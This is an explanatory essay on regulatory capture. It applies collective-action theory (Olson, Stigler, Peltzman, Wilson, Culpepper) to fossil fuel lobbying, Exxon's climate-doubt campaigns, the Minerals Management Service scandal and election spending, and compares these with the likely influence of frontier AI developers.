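# Industry influence over regulation: fossil fuels and frontier AI compared

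## What is regulatory capture, and why are a few large firms expected to achieve it?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, by its own efforts, consistently turns the rules meant to bind it, or their enforcement, away from the public interest and towards its own. Scholars developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century to explain why American agencies meant to restrain railways and airlines often seemed to work for them. Commentators have since invoked it after many kinds of regulatory failure, including the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and they now raise it in discussions of artificial intelligence.

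The standard explanation for how an industry with few votes can capture regulation in a democracy is that a few big firms have much more reason to organise than the public does. The firms form a *concentrated interest*, a small group in which each member has a large stake in a policy. The public forms a *diffuse interest*, a large group in which each member has a small stake, however large the total. The logic is good, but the evidence is patchier, partly because people have used the word "capture" for almost anything an industry has gained from a government.

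### Capture and ordinary influence

Influence is any effect an industry has on policy. All capture involves influence, but much influence is harmless or useful. For example, an oil company might correctly tell an agency that a valve the agency wants to require will fail in deep water. If the agency changes the rule in response, the company has influenced policy and the public is better off.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a test for claims of capture that most accusations fail. The accuser must define the public interest in a way that could be shown to be wrong, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They must also show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift.

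People disagree about how to identify the public interest. Some would infer it from what majorities repeatedly vote for, others from a tally of costs and benefits, and Carpenter and Moss do not choose between the two. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld as a practical standard. This works well when an agency drifts from its instructions, but badly when the industry helped write the statute or when the fight is over whether to have a statute at all, as it is in much of AI policy.

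Many famous examples of capture lack the required evidence of action and intent. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it is only a prediction by one lawyer with a stake in the matter. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business, comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there they find the proof of industry action and intent elusive. They admit that such a high standard will miss some real capture, but accept this because they think false diagnoses are currently the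 more common mistake.

Capture also comes in degrees. If a rule should bring the public $6 billion and the industry weakens it until it brings $1 billion, that is *weak* capture, because the public has lost a lot but is still better off than with no rule. In *strong* capture, the public would be better off scrapping the rule or replacing it entirely. Early theorists worried about industries that obtained regulation to shut out rivals. Carpenter and Moss argue that in most plausible cases of recent decades, firms have instead made rules or enforcement weaker than the public interest requires, which they call *corrosive* capture.

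### The two industries and their tools

Burning coal, oil and gas is the main cause of climate change, and extracting them does local damage, so governments have tried to limit emissions and set conditions on drilling. The fossil fuel industry is old and ranges from a few multinationals, such as ExxonMobil and BP, to a great many small producers. Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The rules for them are new and mostly still in dispute, including whether a developer must test a model for dangerous abilities before release, publish its safety plans, report accidents, or pay for harm. The AI companies also disagree with each other, and some fund candidates who favour lighter rules while others fund candidates who favour stricter ones.

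Both industries use *lobbying*, which means paid, direct attempts to persuade legislators or officials. A lobbyist might bring a draft amendment to a committee's staff, or a technical objection to an agency. Election spending, by contrast, influences who holds office. Very large sums go mostly through *super PACs*, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A company barred from donating to a Senate candidate can usually give millions to a super PAC that buys advertisements praising or attacking that candidate.

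A good deal of this effort goes into *preemption*, a federal law or action that overrides state laws on the same subject. One victory in Washington can cancel an industry's defeats in many state legislatures. Carpenter and Moss give the example of two federal banking agencies that ruled, in the 1990s and early 2000s, that state mortgage laws did not bind federally supervised banks and thrifts. Whether preemption is capture depends on what the federal government puts in place of the state laws. A company that sells in every state has a legitimate reason to want a single set of rules, and a strict federal standard can override lax state ones.

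### Why five firms organise and 300 million people do not

The modern argument about group size comes from *The Logic of Collective Action*, by the American economist Mancur Olson (1965). Olson argued that the members of a large group generally will not act together to further a shared interest, even when they are all rational and agree on the goal. Most social scientists at the time took for granted that they would.

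In a hypothetical industry of five equal firms, a proposed rule would cost $2 billion, or $400 million per firm. A $20 million campaign would lower the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth $40 million to each firm, a tenth of the $400 million it stands to lose, so any one of them would come out ahead by paying for the whole campaign alone.

The rule would bring the public $6 billion, three times what it would cost the firms, but that is only $20 for each of 300 million people. A counter-campaign that restored the lost 10 points would also cost $20 million. It would be worth $600 million to the public, thirty times its cost, but only $2 to each person. No one will spend $20 million, or even an afternoon, to gain $2. Each person would also get the benefit if others paid for the campaign, so the sensible choice for everyone is *free-riding*, which means leaving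 others to pay for something one benefits from regardless.

Companies, like ordinary people, can fail to organise when a cost is spread across many of them. If the same $2 billion cost were divided equally among 500 firms, each would have $4 million at stake, and the campaign would be worth $400,000 to each. No firm would pay for it alone, although the industry as a whole would still stand to gain $200 million. Just over fifty firms would have to split the bill before the contributors came out ahead, and each firm would prefer to let others pay.

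| Group | Stake per member | Value of a 10-point shift to the group | Value to each member | Members needed to cover $20 million and gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 firms | $400 million | $200 million | $40 million | 1 |
| 500 firms | $4 million | $200 million | $400,000 | just over 50 |
| 300 million people | $20 | $600 million | $2 | just over 10 million |

Olson put the condition in general form. A member will pay for the whole effort alone if

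F > C / V

where F is that member's fraction of the group's gain, C is the cost of the effort and V is the gain to the group. For the five firms F is 1/5 and C/V is 20/200, or 1/10, so the condition holds. For the 500 firms F is 1/500 and it fails. For the public C/V is only 1/30, because the campaign is such a bargain, but F is one in 300 million.

Olson called a group like the five firms *privileged* because at least one member gains enough to act alone. In an *intermediate* group, no member gains that much, but there are few enough members to notice who is shirking, so they may or may not strike a deal. In a very large, or *latent*, group, no one notices a missing contribution, and Olson expected such a group to do nothing for its common cause unless it could coerce its members or offer them something that non-members cannot have. He called these penalties and offers selective incentives.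 Trade unions, for example, made membership a condition of employment. The American Medical Association sold doctors journals and help with malpractice suits, and Olson saw its political power as a by-product of these services. The costs of finding members, bargaining with them and running an office also grow with the group.

Even a privileged group tends to do less than its members would jointly like. Suppose that spending a second $20 million would cut the rule's chances by a further 4 points. The five firms together would gain $80 million, but each would gain only $16 million, so no firm acting alone would spend the money. A later encyclopedia entry, *collective action* (Olson, 2008), adds that a very small group can often overcome this problem by bargaining, because each firm's decision visibly changes the others' profits, whereas members of a group of a million have no reason to bargain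 with one another.

Unequal size matters too. If one of the 500 firms carried more than a tenth of the industry's costs, it would gain more than $20 million from the campaign, so it would pay for the whole campaign itself and the other 499 would benefit without contributing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He found a similar pattern in the National Association of Manufacturers, where about 5 per cent of the members supplied about half the money.

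Olson's other evidence was mostly counts. Of 1,247 organisations in a congressional index of lobbies from the late 1940s, 825 represented business. Many trade associations were tiny; in the metal products industry, 153 out of 421 had fewer than twenty members. These figures fit the theory about who organises, but they don't show who wins. Olson thought single industries had disproportionate power over matters that concerned them in particular, such as a tariff or a tax loophole. He saw business as a whole as just another latent group, which had failed to stop progressive taxation or the growth of social welfare laws.

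### What an industry would ask for

Olson explained which groups organize to influence policy. Six years later, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler explained what those groups want from government. He treated regulation as a good that politicians supply and industries buy. His main claim was that industries, "as a rule", acquire their regulation, and that it operates chiefly for their benefit.

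In return for favours, industries offer politicians votes and resources (campaign money, fundraising and jobs for party workers). Politicians' incentive to accept follows from Olson's argument. If a legislator refuses favours to ten large industries, each of the ten will work to elect somebody more obliging. If the legislator grants them, the voters who bear the cost will hardly notice, because each favour costs them too little to justify the effort of learning about it.

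Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products (as butter makers wanted against margarine), and fixed prices. He expected industries to value entry control most, and used oil as an example. The United States then limited oil imports by quota, which raised Americans' fuel costs by $5 billion or more a year. By his estimate, the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. He predicted that every industry with enough political power would seek to keep rivals out. An *incumbent*, or established firm, may gain when rules are costly for newcomers, so it can have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. Large AI companies that call for safety rules are now suspected of this motive.

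Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states put on lorries in the early 1930s. States where railway hauls were long, so that lorries competed less with trains, allowed heavier lorries, as he would expect if railways were shaping the rules. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report another explanation that fits equally well. States with long hauls may have had fewer people, and heavy lorries endanger fewer people on empty roads. Stigler's second test, on the licensing of occupations, gave results that he called "not robust".

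Later events also counted against the strong version of Stigler's theory. Within about a decade, the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, and removed many of the entry barriers that Stigler thought industries valued most. Congress and the agencies had also been adding environmental and consumer rules over industry opposition. Carrigan and Coglianese still credit Stigler with shifting the question from what regulation is supposed to do to who wanted it and why, which seems right. The theory is useful for predicting what firms will ask for, but it needed revision as an account of what they will get.

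### Why the industry gets less than everything

Stigler had written as though only industry made demands on politicians. Sam Peltzman, his colleague at Chicago, corrected this in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In Peltzman's model, as Carrigan and Coglianese explain it, consumers make demands too, and the politician looks for the outcome that wins the most support overall.

Let M be the politician's support, p the price that regulation allows an industry to charge, and π the industry's profit. Then

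M = M(p, π)

Support falls when the price rises, because consumers vote, and it rises with profit, because firms pay. Profit in turn depends on the price. It climbs as the price goes up, until it peaks at the price a monopolist would choose, and after that it falls. The politician does best at the price where

M_π × (dπ/dp) = −M_p

The left side is the support the politician gains from the extra profit when the price rises by one more dollar. The right side is the support lost among consumers from the same increase. Consumers always object to a higher price, so the right side is above zero. The left side must be too, which means profit is still rising when the politician stops raising the price. The price therefore ends up below the monopoly price, and the industry earns less than the maximum profit.

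A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose an industry can make its product for $20 a unit, and the number of units it sells is 100 minus the price in dollars. Its most profitable price is $60, which yields a profit of $1,600. If the politician holds the price to $55, profit falls to $1,575. The firms lose $25, and consumers gain about $212. A small cut from the most profitable price costs the industry so little that a politician would be foolish not to offer one. But the politician won't cut the price all the way to $20, where profit is zero, as long as a dollar of profit wins more support than a dollar of consumers' savings. Olson's argument gives a reason to expect this, because firms are more likely than consumers to notice the money at stake.

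When the model is applied to safety or pollution rules instead of prices, an industry facing any public pressure seems unlikely to escape regulation entirely. The first requirements cost firms little and remove some of what voters dislike, so a mild rule is more likely than none. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this would usually be weak capture, if it is capture at all.

### When the public pays attention

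Olson and Stigler said little about why regulation favours the industry on some issues and goes against it on others. The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought it depended on how a policy distributes its costs and benefits. According to Contemporary Thinkers' reference page on *The Politics of Regulation*, a 1980 book Wilson edited, he had sent his students to study real agencies because he believed capture theory was misguided. The book's conclusion sorts policies into four kinds.

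| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | *Interest-group politics*: two organised sides fight, as railways and truckers did over weight limits | *Client politics*: the winners organise and almost nobody resists, as with oil import quotas |
| **Benefits go to many** | *Entrepreneurial politics*: the losers organise, and a rule passes only if someone rouses the public, as with pollution limits | *Majoritarian politics*: neither side has much reason to organise, as with a general pension scheme |

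Stigler described client politics. The worked example, where a rule imposes large costs on five firms and helps everyone a little, is entrepreneurial politics. Olson's reasoning alone implies that such rules should fail, yet governments adopt them. Wilson explained this by the role of entrepreneurs, the politicians, officials or campaigners who make the public care, often by drawing on a scandal or disaster, and who act for a diffuse group that won't organize itself.

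*Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) describes Wilson's scheme as a classification of policy *changes*, so a law and a later exemption from it can fall into different categories. Imposing a limit on emissions is entrepreneurial politics. Once the limit exists, quietly exempting one company is client politics, because that company benefits and the losers never hear of it. An industry that fails to block a law can still win many small decisions about what the law means.

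In his 2010 book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper treats public attention, which he calls *salience*, as the main variable. The blog post *Quiet politics* (2011) quotes his definition of salience as an issue's importance to the average voter relative to other political issues. *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper 2012), a chapter of the book that the publisher later put online, summarizes the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". When few voters care, managers have two great advantages. They can lobby on a scale that their opponents cannot, and legislators and reporters defer to their expertise. If officials come to depend on an industry for facts, the industry can gain control over policy through that dependence, which is called information capture. When many voters care, M_p in Peltzman's terms has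 grown, and a politician who sides with the managers loses votes.

A study by the political scientist Mark Smith, as reported in American Affairs, fits the pattern. Smith tracked the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, across well over two thousand issues on which it took a position, and found that it tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. The proposed explanation is that issues that unite all of business tend to be prominent, which gives politicians reason to listen to voters. Olson had guessed in 1965 that business as a whole would be a weak lobby, though for a different reason.

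Campaigners work to raise an issue's salience, and firms may work to keep it low or to change what the argument is about. This makes Culpepper's claim harder to test, since an industry may have caused the low salience itself. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) found that business lobbying on low-salience issues seemed to be thriving even after a decade of populist politics.

### Is it really about group size?

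The worked example combines two changes, a problem Olson's critics have spent decades on. Going from five firms to 500 raised the number of firms, but it also cut each firm's stake because the total stayed fixed at $2 billion. If each of the 500 firms instead stood to lose $400 million, the campaign would be worth $40 million to each, and any single firm would still pay for it. So a large membership does not by itself stop a group from acting, as long as newcomers don't dilute what each member stands to gain. Free-riding would still leave the larger group's effort further below what its members would jointly want, but that effort need not be smaller than the five-firm group's.

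When a product becomes safer or the climate cooler, one person's $20 of benefit does not shrink because 299,999,999 others also benefit. The public still fails to organise because each person's stake is tiny next to the price of a campaign. Olson's claim is therefore better stated as a comparison between the stake of the most interested member and the cost of doing anything useful. The number of members still matters because larger groups cost more to organise, and because in many cases, such as a fixed subsidy or a fixed compliance bill, more members mean smaller shares.

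Some critics go further and argue that large groups can have the advantage. If a first small contribution takes almost no effort, millions of them may outweigh a few big ones, especially when big contributors find each further effort harder. The reply is that almost every contribution takes some effort. Even donating online means finding the cause and filling in a form, which may be too much trouble for someone with only $2 at stake. Voting is an exception. Olson thought the effort of voting was so small that many people ignore it, which is one reason legislators can fear a public that will never fund a lobby.

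People also care about more than their own $20. In the example, the counter-campaign costs a thirtieth of what it is worth to the public, so a rich donor who valued other people's gains at a little over three cents on the dollar would pay for all of it. Olson accepted that such motives exist but thought they rarely mattered in economic lobbying. That was an empirical judgement, and the consumer and environmental movements that grew up after he wrote make it look too confident.

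*When and why does business lose* covers the positions of more than a thousand non-state actors on 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Overall, business got its way less often than citizen groups did. It could protect its interests where there was little conflict between interest groups, or where the elected European Parliament had a restricted role. These findings are consistent with Wilson's and Culpepper's arguments, but not with the view that concentrated interests simply win. Like most research of this kind, though, the study counts wins only on proposed laws, so it leaves out the proposals that nobody dared to make. Still, Moss and Carpenter conclude in their volume that the old picture of powerful firms inevitably buying their regulators is increasingly hard to square with the evidence.

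### What to expect from oil companies and AI companies

The theory predicts fairly clearly that the fossil fuel industry will be well organised against climate rules. These rules impose large, visible costs on identifiable companies, while their benefits are spread over the whole world and over people not yet born, who cannot vote or donate. Having thousands of members should make the industry harder to organise, but its largest firms have enough at stake to pay for lobbying that smaller firms benefit from without paying. The industry should have the most influence over matters that get little public attention, such as exemptions, enforcement and the terms of drilling leases, and the least after a disaster has drawn public attention to it. Where capture occurs, it should mostly be corrosive, because the public demands these rules and the firms want fewer of them. Stigler's older model should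 apply instead to import quotas and subsidies.

Judging by their number alone, frontier AI developers look even better placed. A group this small should be privileged several times over, meaning that more than one company could pay for a national campaign from its own expected gains. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts. They mostly feared corrosive capture, which leaves AI with weak regulation or none, though they also worried about rules that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers take up, as a channel for industry influence. These are informed expectations from a small group and don't establish that capture has taken place.

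But Olson's arithmetic holds only if the firms want the same thing. If two of the five firms in the example expected to gain from the rule, perhaps because it would burden their rivals more or because they thought an accident would ruin the whole industry, they would have as much reason to fund support for it as the other three have to fund opposition. The case would then belong in Wilson's top left-hand box, with concentrated interests on both sides, and some of the spending would cancel out. The resulting rules would not necessarily serve the public. Stigler would expect the firms that favour strict rules to favour the sort that newcomers struggle to meet, and the firms that oppose them to call this protectionism, whether or not it is. Nor would the split protect the public on matters where all the developers agree, such as who will supply the government with its technical facts.

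## By what means has the fossil fuel industry influenced climate and drilling rules?

Fossil fuel companies have influenced climate and drilling rules mainly by lobbying Congress and federal agencies, spreading doubt about climate science, courting the officials who oversaw their leases and wells, and funding election campaigns. US law requires companies to disclose much of their lobbying and many of their donations, so researchers can add up the disclosed spending, but the filings rarely show what anyone said or hoped to get. Evidence of the campaigns to spread doubt and the courting of officials comes from internal documents and official investigations, which reveal much more about what people knew and did.

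### Lobbying

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations to report what they spend on federal lobbying and which subjects they lobby on. In *The climate lobby* (2018), the sociologist Robert Brulle used these disclosures to estimate how much of the money went on climate policy. He searched nearly two million electronic records for twelve terms, including "greenhouse", "carbon", "cap and trade", "fuel economy" and "Keystone" (a disputed oil pipeline), and found 64,162 matching reports.

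The reports don't divide an organisation's spending between subjects, so Brulle had to apportion it. For each sector in each year, he calculated

climate lobbying = total lobbying × (matching reports / all reports)

If a sector spent $20 million in a year and a quarter of its reports matched his search terms, he would count $5 million as climate lobbying. This method is crude because it assumes that a matching report cost as much as any other the sector filed, and because a term like "renewable energy" also matches reports from firms that only want a tax credit. The results are more reliable for comparing years and sectors than as exact sums.

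Between 2000 and 2016, organisations spent more than $2 billion (in 2016 dollars) on climate lobbying, or 3.9 per cent of all federal lobbying spending. Annual spending never exceeded $50 million before 2007. It peaked at $362 million in 2009, more than 9 per cent of that year's total, and then fell steeply. Brulle compared the spending with what Congress was doing at the time.

| Congress | Climate hearings | Climate bills introduced | Climate lobbying |
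|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | 18 | 64 | $58.1 million |
| 2003–2004 | 7 | 80 | $57.7 million |
| 2005–2006 | 20 | 100 | $92.5 million |
| 2007–2008 | 157 | 124 | $442.8 million |
| 2009–2010 | 107 | 248 | $715.5 million |
| 2011–2012 | 41 | 114 | $315.3 million |
| 2013–2014 | 53 | 234 | $228.9 million |
| 2015–2016 | 51 | 92 | $153.8 million |

In Drexel University's *Fossil Fuel Industries*, Brulle says that companies work hardest against climate laws "when the greatest threat presents itself". Members of Congress introduced almost as many climate bills in 2013–2014 as in 2009–2010, but there was less than a third as much lobbying. Brulle attributes the drop to divided control of Congress and the presidency, which he says made the later bills mostly symbolic. In 2009 the Democrats held both chambers and the White House and had promised a climate law. That June the House passed the Waxman-Markey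 bill, which would have capped national emissions, by 219 votes to 212.

One would expect the same from the arithmetic of the five firms, because a campaign is only worth paying for when there is a real chance of losing. Spending is therefore a poor measure of power. The industry spent the most when climate policy drew the most public attention, which is when Culpepper would expect business to be weakest. In years when it lobbied little, it may already have been getting its way.

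Electric utilities, many of which burned coal and gas, spent $554 million over the period, more than the fossil fuel sector ($370 million) or transport ($252 million). Another $628 million came from 231 smaller kinds of organisation, none of which accounted for more than 2 per cent of the total.

Brulle's best-known figure is that companies outspent environmental organisations and renewable energy firms by about ten to one. Those companies include utilities, transport companies and general business associations such as the US Chamber of Commerce, as well as fossil fuel companies. Environmental organisations spent roughly $60 million, about 3 per cent of all climate lobbying, and the fossil fuel sector alone outspent them by about six to one. This gap fits Olson's expectation that people who share a diffuse interest will spend far less on it than they have at stake.

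Disclosure reports also leave out a lot. They cover only paid lobbyists who make more than one contact with officials and spend over a fifth of their time lobbying. They omit advertising, public relations and the rallying of outside groups, on which organisations spend about as much as they do on lobbying, according to an estimate Brulle cites. They also omit volunteers, which probably understates environmental lobbying more than industry lobbying, though Brulle thinks volunteers' occasional visits count for little against professionals who are in the Capitol all year. State lobbying appears only in state records. In California, oil and gas companies have opposed climate and worker-safety bills. *The fossil fuel industry is spending record amounts* (Winters, 2026) reports that a coalition of environmental groups put the companies' lobbying there at more than $17 million.

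The reports also don't record what lobbyists tell officials, which worries Brulle more than the amounts spent. Nobody from the other side is in the room to correct a misleading claim, and an official who hears one side's account often enough may come to accept it as fact.

### Coal against gas

A lobbying report usually names a bill but not whether the client supported it, which matters because companies in the same sector did not all want the same thing. Kim, Urpelainen and Yang (2016), in *Electric utilities and American climate policy*, studied utilities' lobbying in 2009 and 2010. As Brulle summarises their results, utilities with a lot of gas-fired capacity tended to lobby for climate legislation, while those with a lot of coal lobbied against it. A gas plant emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as a coal plant, so a carbon price would have hurt coal-burning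 utilities much more and might have raised their rivals' profits.

Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch (2016), in *Corporate environmental performance and lobbying*, compared companies' emissions with their lobbying budgets and found a U-shaped curve, in which the dirtiest and the cleanest companies lobbied heavily on climate legislation and those in the middle spent relatively little. This is good evidence for the part of Olson's theory about stakes. A company in the middle could expect a climate law to affect it little, so it had little reason to pay for a campaign for or against one.

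Grumbach (2015) was more suspicious of the companies that backed climate laws. Some belonged both to the US Climate Action Partnership, which supported legislation, and to the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, which opposed it. Grumbach thinks they preferred no law and joined the supporters as a hedge in case one passed. When the threat of legislation faded, the Partnership's companies stopped lobbying for it. This view is compatible with that of Kim and colleagues, who showed that utilities followed their interests but didn't claim that any utility cared about the climate. A gas-heavy utility might have gained from one bill and still have hedged against a worse one. It is also unclear whether the big oil companies' later support for carbon pricing was a real preference or a hedge.

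The fight over the 2009 bill had money on both sides, so it was at least partly what Wilson called interest-group politics. Brulle suspects that divisions such as the one between coal and gas producers shaped the legislation more than environmental groups did. His ten-to-one ratio compares sectors, so it can't be converted into a ratio of opponents to supporters.

### Doubt about the science

Companies could disagree about a bill but share an interest in limiting public alarm about the climate. In 1989, a year after the United Nations set up its scientific panel on climate change, American companies and trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition. Its members came from the oil, coal, electricity and car industries and included Exxon, Mobil and the American Petroleum Institute, the main trade association for oil and gas. For more than a decade, the coalition argued that the science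 was too uncertain to justify compulsory cuts in emissions.

The coalition's campaign contradicted its own advisers. In 1995 its technical committee, which included industry scientists, drafted a primer on climate science for members. The draft described the basis of the greenhouse effect, and the potential impact of human emissions on climate, as "well established". It also reviewed the main contrarian theories and found them unconvincing. The coalition's leaders approved the primer but had the section on contrarian theories removed. Andrew Revkin reported this in The New York Times in 2009, after the documents surfaced in a lawsuit. William O'Keefe, who had helped to lead the coalition, told Revkin that the leaders had not been aware of any gap between the campaign and their advisers' views, which is hard to reconcile with the removal of that section.

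The coalition's budget in 1997 was about $1.7 million, far less than the same industries later spent on lobbying. Its members came to disagree over whether denial was worth the embarrassment, and some left, including BP in 1997, Shell in 1998 and Ford in 1999. The coalition closed in 2002.

In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute hosted a group, including representatives of Exxon and Chevron, that drew up a plan to publicise scientific doubts about climate change. The plan defined victory partly as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science. This is an unusually clear statement of the intent that Carpenter and Moss's test requires.

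Exxon's record is unusually well documented because its scientists had studied the greenhouse effect since the late 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared 187 documents from 1977 to 2014, including internal papers, scientific publications, and "advertorials", the paid opinion pieces the company placed in The New York Times. It classified each document by its position on whether climate change was real and human-caused. Among those that took a position, 83 per cent of the peer-reviewed papers and 80 per cent of the internal documents accepted that it was. Only 12 per cent of the advertorials did, while 81 per cent expressed doubt.

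ExxonMobil accused Supran and Oreskes of selecting documents to suit their conclusion. A better objection is that many of the advertorials came from Mobil, while the early internal research was Exxon's. The two were separate companies until 1999, so comparing Exxon's research with Mobil's advertising would prove little. The researchers answered in 2020 with more documents, and concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public.

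In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared all the known warming projections that the company's scientists had recorded, and in many cases modelled themselves, between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections proved accurate, which made them at least as good as those of academic and government scientists. The average projected warming was about 0.2°C per decade. The company's scientists had also estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 2000 ExxonMobil was still running an advertorial titled "Unsettled Science".

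Exxon's scientists published many of their results in journals that any specialist could read, so this history is not quite the story of a company secret that people often describe. The federal government had NASA and other agencies of its own and did not rely on Exxon for climate science, so this was not information capture in the ordinary sense. The advertorials, which went to newspaper readers, make most sense as an attempt to keep the issue's salience low, because voters who think scientists are still arguing have less reason to punish a politician for doing nothing.

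Congressional Democrats have since collected more internal documents and, in a report covered by Heatmap's *The Best Idea From Today's Big Oil Hearing*, accused fossil fuel companies of deceiving the public and investors. The companies' message has also changed. According to Gas Outlook, oil majors now put a lot of effort into presenting natural gas as central to the move to cleaner energy. Gas Outlook puts low-carbon projects at 6 per cent of ExxonMobil's capital spending and 4 per cent of Chevron's.

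### The Minerals Management Service

From 1982 to 2010, a single agency in the Interior Department, the Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of what they produced, and wrote and enforced the safety rules for offshore drilling. Drilling brought the Treasury billions of dollars a year, and the officials who decided whether a well was safe worked for the same managers as those who brought in the money.

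The scandal began with the collection of royalties, which companies could pay in oil and gas instead of cash. A small office near Denver sold the fuel on the open market. In September 2008 Earl Devaney, the Interior Department's inspector general, reported that nearly a third of the office's staff had accepted gifts and hospitality from the companies they did business with between 2002 and 2006. Two of them had done so at least 135 times. Some had used drugs or had sexual relationships with industry representatives. The office had also let buyers revise more than a hundred bids after winning them. Devaney estimated that these changes, almost all in the buyers' favour, cost taxpayers about $4.4 million.

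On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while working on a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil poured into the sea for 87 days. The agency had exempted BP's plans for the well from detailed environmental review. It had also for years failed to require offshore operators to adopt formal safety management systems, which the industry preferred to keep voluntary. BP had written to oppose a compulsory version seven months before the explosion. In May 2010 the inspector general's office published a second report, on inspectors in Louisiana who had accepted sports trips and meals from companies they inspected. One had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with it.

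In its 2011 report *Deep Water*, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster found that the Minerals Management Service had lacked the money, training and engineering knowledge to oversee deepwater drilling, and that the pursuit of revenue had taken priority over safety. Many people drew the simpler conclusion that the industry had captured its regulator.

The Denver office comes close to passing Carpenter and Moss's test. The public interest was easy to define as a fair price for public oil. Companies gave the gifts deliberately, and the revised bids moved money from taxpayers to buyers, although nobody showed that a particular gift led to a particular revision. The amount was also tiny compared with the billions the agency collected.

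The case that capture caused the explosion is weaker. The Denver staff sold oil and had no part in approving wells. In *Captured by Disaster?*, a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, Christopher Carrigan argues that the agency favoured production and revenue because Congress and successive presidents wanted it to, with considerable public support. An agency that does what elected politicians ask is not captured in the strict sense, even if the result is a disaster. The industry may have won over the politicians first, but that is a different claim and would need evidence about lobbying and elections, not ski trips. The resistance to compulsory safety systems looks more like corrosive capture than anything that happened in Denver, because the industry openly opposed a specific rule and the agency held back from imposing it for years.

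Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, had already announced the end of the royalty sales programme in 2009. In May 2010 he ordered the agency split into three bodies: one to lease the seabed, another to enforce safety, and a third to collect the money. This was meant to keep inspectors who stop a rig from reporting to a boss who needs its revenue. The split removed that conflict of interest, but it couldn't by itself give inspectors the engineering knowledge they lacked, and most of the people who had that knowledge worked for the industry.

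### Election money

In 2010 the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision opened the way for companies to fund super PACs. Oil and gas companies and their owners then increased their spending through outside groups from $2 million to more than $150 million over four presidential elections. These figures come from Kirk's *The fossil fuel industry spent $219 million*, which uses data from OpenSecrets, a non-partisan group that tracks political money.

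The $219 million in the title is the total the industry gave in the 2024 elections. About $67 million went to candidates and about $151 million to parties and outside groups. Republicans received 88 per cent of what the industry gave to members of Congress and presidential candidates, up from about 66 per cent in 1992. The total covers only oil and gas, since OpenSecrets tracks coal mining and electric utilities separately.

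Other counts for the same elections vary widely. Bloomberg Government's *Crypto’s Political Machine Amasses $263 Million to Rival Big Oil* (2025), also based on OpenSecrets data, puts the industry's spending just below $263 million, perhaps because more filings had come in by then. *Big Oil Spent $450 Million to Influence Trump & the 119th Congress* (2025), by the advocacy group Climate Power, also counts lobbying and advertising and gives a total of $445 million. It attributes $96 million of this to support for Donald Trump. All these totals omit donations to non-profit groups that can keep their donors' names secret.

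According to *The Billion Dollar Deal* (2026), a report by Democratic staff of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, Trump asked oil executives at a Mar-a-Lago dinner in April 2024 to raise $1 billion for his campaign and offered tax breaks and deregulation in return. The staff write that the executives agreed, and they call the arrangement corrupt. But they estimate that the industry contributed about $201 million to support Trump and allied Republicans, plus $19 million for the inauguration, which together is about a fifth of what Trump had requested. Trump had also favoured drilling long before the dinner. Kirk cites a 2019 study which found that oil and gas companies tend to reward legislators who already vote their way, so a donation followed by a favourable decision doesn't necessarily mean the donation bought the decision.

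*The money behind the ads* (2026), by the Follow the Oil and Gas Money Project, traced $178.97 million given for the 2026 midterm elections to more than 280 companies and their trade associations, owners and employees. Nearly all of it backed Republicans. The Koch companies gave $47 million, and the pipeline company Energy Transfer and its executives and staff gave almost $31 million. Together, they gave over two-fifths of the total. Koch also has large businesses outside oil and gas, and the total without it would be about $132 million. The count also includes a few electric utilities.

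A few large contributors paid for a campaign that benefits hundreds of firms, an imbalance Olson would have recognised. But ExxonMobil, the biggest company, was not among the largest contributors. It and its employees ranked twenty-fourth on the project's list, with $1.1 million, while CrownQuest, a far smaller oil producer, ranked fourth with $9.8 million, all from individuals. ExxonMobil may also have contributed indirectly, since its dues help to support the American Petroleum Institute, which gave $8 million. Some owners of private oil companies were probably following their personal politics as much as their firms' interests, so the totals likely include money that wasn't given purely to benefit the industry.

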